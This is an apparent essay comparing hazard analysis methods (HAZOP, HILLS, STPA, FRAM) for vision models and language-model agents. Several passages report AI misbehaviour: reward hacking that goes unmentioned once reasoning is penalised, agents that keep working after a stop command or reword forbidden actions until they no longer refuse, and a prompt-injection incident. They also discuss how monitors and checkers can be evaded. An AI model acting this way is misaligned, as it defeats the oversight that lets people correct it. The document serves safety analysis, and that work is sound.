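*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* applies its method, HILLS, to an underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock without a human pilot. The vehicle uses a vision model called YOLO to detect and locate objects in camera images. HILLS divides the analysis into three levels. The system level covers hardware, users and data transmission, the lifecycle level covers the steps in building the model, such as collecting and labelling images, and the innermost level covers the model itself. In a model with up to five layers, each layer is a node. In a larger model, analysts group the layers by function into blocks, which gives nodes such as "feature extracting" and "object detection".

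HILLS adds five guidewords for the lifecycle and innermost levels.

| Guideword | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Wrong | A setting or data value is wrong |
| Invalid | A data value or flow is invalid, and may conflict with other components |
| Incomplete | A data value is incomplete |
| Perturbed | An outside attacker has altered the data |
| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data |

These are two of the published rows for the "feature extracting" node.

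| Deviation | Latent hazard | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise extracting | Wrong outputs | Too few layers | Use a deeper model |
| Wrong extracting | Wrong outputs | Unsuitable kernel size | Match the kernel size to the dataset |

The kernel size is the size of the image patch a filter examines at one time. The published extract has six rows for this node, and in each the cause is a setting the developers chose. The other rows list an unspecified setting, a learning rate that is too high, and poor settings in a pooling layer, which condenses the image data.

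The rows are useful because developers can correct such settings and retrain the model. However, they explain why a model might perform badly in general. A team could not use them to learn why a vehicle with a sensible kernel size mistook a particular rock for the dock. For the unspecified setting, HILLS recommends explainable-AI methods to locate the fault, so analysts would still need another technique to find the specific cause.

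HILLS calls deviations at the two inner levels "latent" hazards because they can do harm only through the system level. Analysts therefore have to connect a fault in the model with something the vehicle does. HILLS suggests matching guidewords, so that "no localisation" at the lifecycle level might explain "no action" by the vehicle, but acknowledges that this works only if the analysts happen to choose the same word at both levels. It also sketches a network of probabilities to link the levels, but the numbers are illustrative and using the network in practice remains an open problem.

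### Layers of a language model

People designed the layers of a language model too. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process information at each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). A team could record these functions as the design intent, but every attention layer would have the same intent. That intent also wouldn't specify which information a layer should move when the office assistant chooses a file to attach, because training determines that.

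This problem is milder for the blocks of a vision model. Training also determines which features they extract, but the underwater vehicle's model has one narrow job, and developers can test whether a block helps with it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that large components of a language model play many unrelated roles. The same layer may help to answer a medical question, write code and choose an email address, so no single intent would fit it.

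Some of the causes that HILLS finds also apply to language models, which can have too few layers or be trained with a poor learning rate. But those faults would affect everything the agent does, and a developer would not add layers to correct one kind of wrong email.

### Written reasoning as an internal flow

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. People can read this text and the scaffold can often log it, so the team can use it to observe the model partway through a task. If the office assistant writes "the March file is the most recent" and then attaches the wrong invoice, the team has a possible cause to investigate. The text isn't a flow between two components of the model, though, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the tool call.

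OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) gives evidence that this is worthwhile. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its grading instead of doing the task. GPT-4o could detect it by reading the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, and monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The researchers also made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, and found benefits as long as the optimisation was light.

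Training that acts on a model's written reasoning can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to that reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms. Meanwhile, solution characteristics associated with reward hacking increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

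A team that tracked the vocabulary of hacking would have seen it fall by 61% and concluded that the model was improving. A rough calculation shows how misleading that drop would have been. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the associated characteristics, every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 silent, 89 openly mentioned) would have become 126 by the end (46 silent, 80 openly mentioned). Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth.

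Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning. The penalty therefore probably caused the fall, although two small runs are limited evidence.

A HAZOP team can still include the reasoning as a flow. A mention of a shortcut is a good reason to investigate, but the team should treat the lack of one as much weaker evidence, because by the end of Google's run more than a third of shortcuts went unmentioned. The guideword "omission" describes this deviation, but to detect it the team would need to compare the reasoning with a second record, such as the submitted code.

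The omission occurred because the training system penalised text that it should not have. A team could find this fault by diagramming the training software and checking which graders receive the model's reasoning. This check fits naturally at HILLS's lifecycle level, and it would identify a cause that an engineer can fix. The team would have to get the answer from the model's developer, since the company that builds an agent rarely trains the model.

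Even if graders never see a model's reasoning, a flawed reward could make that reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares pairs of models trained from the same starting point on three tasks, one with a flawed reward and one with the correct reward. A monitoring model reads their reasoning and tries to predict reward hacking. The paper offers a remedy that developers can use without knowing what the flaw is, which matters because a developer who knew would correct the reward.

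Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any model current in October 2026, and that the test did not exist when Google released the model. Some reasoning may not appear as text. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it operate outside the usual step-by-step thinking. If models do more of their reasoning this way, a log of the written reasoning will cover less of it.

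### Features and circuits

Interpretability researchers study the model's internal activity directly. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and circuits, which are connected parts that together carry out a specific computation.

Ameisen and colleagues find features by training a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers. This network has millions of features, but only around a hundred are active at each position in a text. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influenced each other and the model's next token. They add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference where the imitation is inexact.

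Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers tested this by suppressing the Texas features in the real model and activating features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

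In this example, the graph looks much like a HAZOP diagram, with a "Texas" node and flows into and out of it. The method does not always work this well.

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The imitation's most likely next token matches the original model's | Small 18-layer model | 50% of test prompts |
| Completeness: how much of the input to important nodes the graph accounts for | Small 18-layer model | 0.80 out of 1 |
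| Replacement: a stricter score that rewards complete explanations | Small 18-layer model | 0.61 out of 1 |
| The graph gives the researchers satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter of prompts tried |

The 50% figure comes from a hard test, since the researchers left out tokens the original model predicted with high confidence. But Lindsey and colleagues say that even in their successful cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

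The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model moved information from one position to another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how the model recognised the right one. In another test, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its origin. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the imitation was poor because the prompt was unusual. This is a serious limitation for safety analysts, who care a great deal about unusual inputs.

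### Parts that nobody designed

A feature's label describes what the feature responds to, not what it should do, but a team could supply that design intent for some features. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in which recognising a name suppresses the model's "can't answer" features. A team could reasonably decide that these features should stay active whenever the model lacks the facts. Applying "commission" to the recognition features would then suggest that some invented answers occur because the model treats an unfamiliar name as a known one, which is a far better entry than "the model produced it".

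But a HAZOP team would have struggled to find this circuit by going through a diagram, because attribution graphs normally show only active features and the important feature here was inactive. The researchers found it by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an unknown one, "Michael Batkin". They had to choose a behaviour to investigate before they could find its parts, whereas a HAZOP team starts with the parts and uses them to discover behaviours.

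The list of parts also depends on how researchers look for them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activity as a small number of active features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In one case, with 131,000 features, the runs shared only 30% of their features. The features also depend on the autoencoder's size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that small autoencoders miss some features, while the features of large ones often break down into features from smaller ones.

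Later work makes this instability look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur between runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict its output. Each unstable feature has little effect on its own, and the unstable features reflect structure that also recurs, though each run divides it differently. A team might therefore get a fairly reliable list of the most influential features, but the boundaries between the rest would be partly arbitrary.

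A team analysing a plant may disagree about node boundaries but can still inspect the pipes, whereas in a language model the connections may be in doubt too. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the type of imitation network that Ameisen and colleagues used. In a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, the network could replace a chain of several steps with direct links and still match the model's behaviour. Preliminary evidence from real language models suggests that two versions of the method sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. A team relying on the wrong diagram might place a safeguard on a route the model does not use. Experiments on the model itself, such as the swap of Texas for California, are the best protection against this.

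Scale is also an obstacle. An attribution graph explains one token in one context, so a 100-token email could need 100 graphs, and a different request would need new ones. Even after researchers remove the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. With the default settings, one example graph shrank to 55 nodes, about the number of cells in the calendar agent's worksheet, but its completeness score was then only 0.70.

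Discovered parts can therefore help a team investigate a deviation it already knows about, if someone confirms the explanation by experiment. They can't yet serve as HAZOP nodes, because no one can show that the list of parts is complete or say what most of them are supposed to do. Many teams also lack the access to the model's internal activity that this analysis requires. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe public software for drawing attribution graphs, but the models they list for one library are small and open, with about one to four billion weights.

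Developers could also build models that are easier to divide. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful account of what influenced an output. The account must predict what happens when someone alters those influences, and the model's training must have covered that kind of alteration. For example, if researchers test an explanation by masking part of the context, the model should have seen masked contexts during training. Developers can design a model to meet these conditions and check that it does, which brings it closer to something an engineer could analyse. But the conditions only cover whether explanations are accurate, so a team would still have to decide what each part of the model should do.

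A team may be able to benefit from looking inside the model without dividing it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes small trained detectors, called probes, that recognise it in real time. A probe is like a temperature sensor on a sealed vessel, and it belongs under safeguards in a worksheet. The team should then treat the probe's output as another flow and ask what the scaffold does if an alarm is missing, late or false.

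## Setting limits at the tool boundary, and analysing control actions instead

The gate for the telecom agent enforced one written policy on one action, regardless of why the model would have broken it. Doshi and colleagues propose a general version, a checker that intercepts every tool call before it runs and that the agent can't bypass. They want guarantees about where data can go and when tools can run, and they accept a less useful and less independent agent in return. They object to using a second model as the filter because it only makes failures less likely, and a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once.

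### Turning requirements into rules

The calendar agent's two specifications lead to different kinds of rule. SPEC1 keeps an event's details from anyone who isn't attending it, so it restricts where data can flow. SPEC2 requires an email to every attendee after an update, so it restricts the order of calls. Developers then assign flows to four lists.

| List | What the checker does | Calendar example |
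|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the flow | Private data going into `send_email` |
| Mustlist | Requires the flow | One email to each attendee after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits the flow without asking | The first email to each attendee after an update |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email |

The checker can apply these rules only if the kind of data it is handling is labelled. MCP currently offers only a few optional annotations. Doshi and colleagues would require labels that show at least what a tool can do (such as read, write or execute), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified. A rule could then block data labelled "private" from any tool that can write to an outside system. If the label for personal information is "unsure", the checker asks the user.

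One such rule can cover many causes. In an incident that Doshi and colleagues cite, malicious instructions led an agent to read private files on GitHub and publish their contents there. A rule that kept private data out of public posts would also apply if the model made the same mistake without an attacker.

Developers can also choose how strict to be. The most conservative policy in the proposal would block all emails once the agent has called `list_events`, to keep private details from leaking. But the agent has to list the events to find a clash, so this policy would also block the notification that SPEC2 requires. A more practical option is to hide unrelated events before the model writes the email. If the context contains only the work meeting and its new time, the model can't reveal the appointment. The scaffold would need a fresh context for this step, because the model has already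 read about the appointment while looking for clashes.

Enforcing a required call remains harder than blocking a forbidden one. If the model hasn't written the email, the checker could hold back the agent's closing message until the model writes it, or send a standard email itself.

### What the Alloy check covered

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea by modelling it in Alloy, a logic-based language with an analyser that searches for cases in which a stated property fails. Their model contains the tools, the steps of a run, and the labelled messages. A leak occurs if private data reaches a tool not authorised to receive it. The safeguards include asking the user before data goes to an untrusted destination.

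The analyser examined every possible run up to a set size. Without the policies, it quickly found runs in which private data ended up in an external email. With the policies, it found no violations but still found useful runs, such as one that creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants. The useful runs matter because a policy that blocked every call would also prevent leaks.

The analyser covers every run the rules permit, so nobody has to predict which one a language model would produce. A HAZOP team could not go through that many runs by hand.

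The check covers only bounded runs of a small example, with no language model and no real calendar. In Alloy, the modeller labels a message "private", but a working agent needs software to attach the right label and keep it attached when the model paraphrases the message. The result therefore shows that the rules prevent leaks if the labels are right. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built a checker for real agent frameworks, or measured how many risky interactions it would catch and how soon users would tire of its questions.

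### Harm that the rules allow

Some labels are easy to get right. For SPEC1, the scaffold can take them from each event's attendee list. But if the user accidentally invites Bob to the medical appointment, the rule will let the agent discuss it with him. Labels such as "contains personal information" need judgement, and a wrong one produces no error message. Doshi and colleagues think companies can probably trust labels on their own tools. For tools from an open market, they suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring someone to certify the labels.

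An agent can also do harm without making a tool call that breaks a rule, because people act on what it tells them. *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) studies systems that retrieve documents and answer an analyst's questions. In its model, harm can follow when the analyst makes a decision based on the answer. The paper rates six hazard scenarios for an invented business-intelligence system, and only undetected poor output scores high for both technical risk and severity. Labels for confidentiality and trust would do little to prevent this, since a model can draw a wrong conclusion from verified public documents.

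A permitted call can also have a harmful purpose. Suppose the calendar agent moves a budget meeting to a time when the plan's main critic will be on a flight. The agent is allowed to move meetings, it notifies everyone, and it reveals nothing private, so it satisfies both specifications. Several permitted calls can also combine to do harm. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that must not target civilians but could do so by performing "look" and "shoot" as separate actions. A rule about the order of calls could block that combination, but only if someone had anticipated it.

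### Requirements for general-purpose agents

Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because precise requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose one. A narrow agent can still use the most capable models. If a company builds a narrow calendar agent on a general-purpose model, any guarantee comes from the checker and the three tools, so it would still hold if the company replaced the model.

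The argument is stronger for an agent that takes on almost any task. A coding agent may have a tool that runs shell commands, and it is hard to tell from the label "execute" what a particular command will do. One of Carlucci and colleagues' constraints would help by restricting an agent's permissions to the minimum its current task requires, but someone has to work out that minimum for each task. If a language model does it, the guarantee depends on a model again.

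Some limits make sense for every task. For example, a developer could cap how much data leaves its network to make a model's weights harder to steal. Such limits can prevent a few severe harms, but they don't stop the agent from writing bad code or giving bad advice. Doshi and colleagues accept that agents are unsuitable for some work, and that high-stakes settings may call for very limited autonomy or no agent at all.

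### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the source of the calendar agent's requirements, is the main alternative to HAZOP for this kind of system. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, each of which sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. Next they identify when each control action would be unsafe, and finally they look for scenarios that could lead to those unsafe actions.

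A controller has a process model (its beliefs about the process) and a control algorithm that chooses actions based on those beliefs. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer disables the thrusters while the craft is still in the air, because its process model wrongly shows that it has landed. The software worked as designed, so a search for broken parts would not have found the problem.

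The analyst asks four questions about each control action. The table applies them to the calendar agent's `send_email` call and gives the closest guideword for each from the HAZOP of the same flow.

| Could it be unsafe if the agent... | Unsafe control action | HAZOP guideword |
|---|---|---|
| Does not send the email? | The agent moves the meeting but does not email Bob | Omission |
| Sends the email? | The agent sends Bob details of an event he is not attending | Subtle wrong value (body) |
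| Sends it too early, too late or out of order? | The agent emails Bob before the update succeeds, or after he has left for the noon meeting | Early, late |
| Stops too soon or continues too long? | N/A for one email; in a series, the agent stops after telling three of eight attendees | Omission |

The duration question suits continuous actions, such as braking, better than tool calls. Carlucci and colleagues left the duration column empty for all seven control actions in their analysis.

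For this call, the methods find mostly the same failures, but STPA requires more detail about the circumstances. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* divides an unsafe action into a controller, a type, an action and a context. For example, an operator (controller) provides (type) the command to open a train's doors (action) while the train is moving (context). Analysts list the contexts by combining values in the process model, such as whether the train is moving and whether it is at a platform.

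For `send_email`, a team could use three yes-or-no facts: whether the update succeeded, whether the recipient is attending the meeting, and whether the body contains only that meeting's details. These give $2^3 = 8$ contexts, and sending is safe only when all three answers are yes. A program can check the first two facts from the log and the attendee list. Paraphrases make the third hard to check, as they do for the HAZOP row on the email body.

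STPA starts with 12 cells to examine (three tool calls times four questions), compared with 54 for the HAZOP. It treats tool results as feedback and considers their faults later, as possible causes. The work grows at that stage, and Carlucci and colleagues generated about 250 scenarios for the 22 unsafe control actions they identified, or roughly 11 each.

### Where STPA sees more

Drawing the control loops can show that a flow is missing. In the HAZOP of the calendar agent, no guideword revealed that the agent can't read Bob's reply. An STPA team that drew the email as a control action would look for feedback showing its effect and find none.

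STPA also treats the user as a controller. In the calendar example, the user agreed to move the meeting to 3 PM, but the agent's question didn't mention what its email would say. The team could record that the user approved the change without the information needed to prevent the leak. They could use that entry to justify showing the user the draft, without having to explain why the model added the appointment.

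Starting from losses also helps define design intent. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied a modified STPA to an assistant that recommends outdoor trails, treating its language model as an unreliable component. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. One was that the assistant might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions. A HAZOP team could record this as a wrong value in the final message, but only after deciding that a good recommendation must account for the conditions. Asking what hikers could lose leads more directly to that requirement, so it could help find compliant hazards, which break no written rule.

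But a long list may still be incomplete, and someone has to choose which hazards to act on. Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards. Charnetzki and Pomales, who also used STPA, reduced their list to six scenarios because they found that long lists quickly became overwhelming and repetitive.

### The organisation around a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed their generic AI company from public documents. They used STPA and its two companion methods to look for ways people could lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the coding agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

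Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) examines a description of how an organisation is supposed to work. It produced about 50 findings on gaps and inconsistencies in the public record. For example, the documents name an officer who can approve a temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody who can pause or restrict a model's use. They describe security controls in some detail, but not who keeps the underlying policies up to date. A company may have settled these matters privately, so the findings concern what outsiders can verify.

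STPA identified delays that could make a correct decision useless. In one scenario, the safety team shuts down an agent after it has produced harmful output, because the warning arrived late or the approval procedure took too long. According to public descriptions, human review happens about 30 minutes after an interaction, which is long enough for an agent to take many actions.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for harm from ordinary variation in work when nothing has failed. It produced four patterns:

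- Pressure to work faster gradually weakens permissions, review and monitoring together.
- A new model arrives while the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- Code and tests written by the agent become the standard for judging its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code, and check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

A HAZOP team could find the late shutdown by applying "late" to the shutdown command, provided its diagram included the safety staff. The team would have more trouble finding the problem of the reviewer who trusts a clear explanation, because every message in that case arrives as intended.

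These are hypotheses about a typical company, and Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to confirm them. They also chose not to rank the hypotheses by severity or likelihood. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so its patterns do not cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring.

Bellay and colleagues argue more broadly that developers should redesign an agent's interfaces as well as train the model to behave better. They compare training to what safety engineers call the "person approach", which blames and retrains whoever made an error. The alternative is the "system approach", which accepts that errors will happen and changes the surroundings to limit them. One reason they give for redesigning the interfaces is that a small change in a model's input can greatly change its output. Another is that an agent working in a loop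 may refuse a forbidden action at first, then keep rewording it until it no longer recognises the action as forbidden.

The paper recommends restricting inputs and outputs to a small formal language that other software can check, and designing tools that reject unreasonable values. Other suggestions, such as having a second agent criticise the plan or asking the agent to justify its actions, depend more on the model. Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications for attacking real systems, which is a reason to give these suggestions less weight. The paper proposes a research direction and reports no experiments, so it does not show how safe a system built from unsafe agents could be.

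### Whether STPA escapes the opacity problem

In STPA's last step, analysts work out why a controller would act unsafely, which a HAZOP team also has to write under "cause". *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a formal way to do this, intended to help analysts who get stuck and to expose gaps in their scenarios. It divides the possible causes into four classes, which the table applies to a leak from the calendar agent.

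| Class of scenario | Calendar example | How a team could investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The controller acts unsafely despite correct feedback | The calendar data is correct, but the model mentions the appointment to Bob | No design to read |
| The controller acts unsafely because of bad feedback | `list_events` wrongly lists Bob as attending the appointment | Compare the result with the calendar |
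| Something interferes with a correct action | The model writes a safe email, but the scaffold attaches the full calendar | Read the scaffold's code |
| The action arrives, but the process responds unexpectedly | Bob's account automatically forwards the email outside the company | Check the account's settings |

A team can investigate three of the four classes without looking inside the model. The fourth contains the model-originated hazards, and STPA is no better than HAZOP at finding their causes. Engineers could find the spacecraft variable that recorded a landing and trace what had set it, but a language model has no list of variables that serves as its process model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI controller's process model as its understanding of the process from training. Analysts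 can't read out that understanding and compare it with the facts.

The scenarios from Carlucci and colleagues show this gap in practice. They used a language model to draft the scenarios and a separate instance to group them into 35 types. One type, "completion bias", covers an agent that continues writing code after a stop command. The proposed cause is that the agent's learned policy favours finishing the task over stopping, which largely restates the behaviour. The scenario type is still useful, because a team could test the agent with stop commands at different points in a task and have the scaffold, rather than the agent, end the process.

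A more worrying action in their analysis is the agent writing code that contains vulnerabilities or backdoors. They link it to only one of the 35 types, in which a controller becomes too confident and stops checking outputs. That might explain a careless vulnerability, but not a deliberate backdoor.

STPA can also bring the analysis back to the scaffold. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the four questions to a tool that uses a language model to assist hazard analysis. The hazards it describes include an unlogged model call, a report sent before its errors are resolved, and instructions that change between runs. The paper treats these as properties of the software around the model. They are worth fixing, and a HAZOP of the same interfaces could probably find most of them.

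Barrett and colleagues instead make a human the controller and place the AI inside the process that the human controls. The analyst asks what the human might wrongly believe about the AI. For example, developers may think they have trained a model to pursue one goal when the reward favours another, and their tests may not distinguish the two. The framework does not try to solve alignment. Its table of causes is a set of prompts for the analyst, which Barrett and colleagues compare to guidewords. But developers can examine their own evidence even if they can't read the model's goals. If none of their tests separates the two goals, they can record that as a cause of misplaced trust and keep the model's permissions narrow until they have a test that does.
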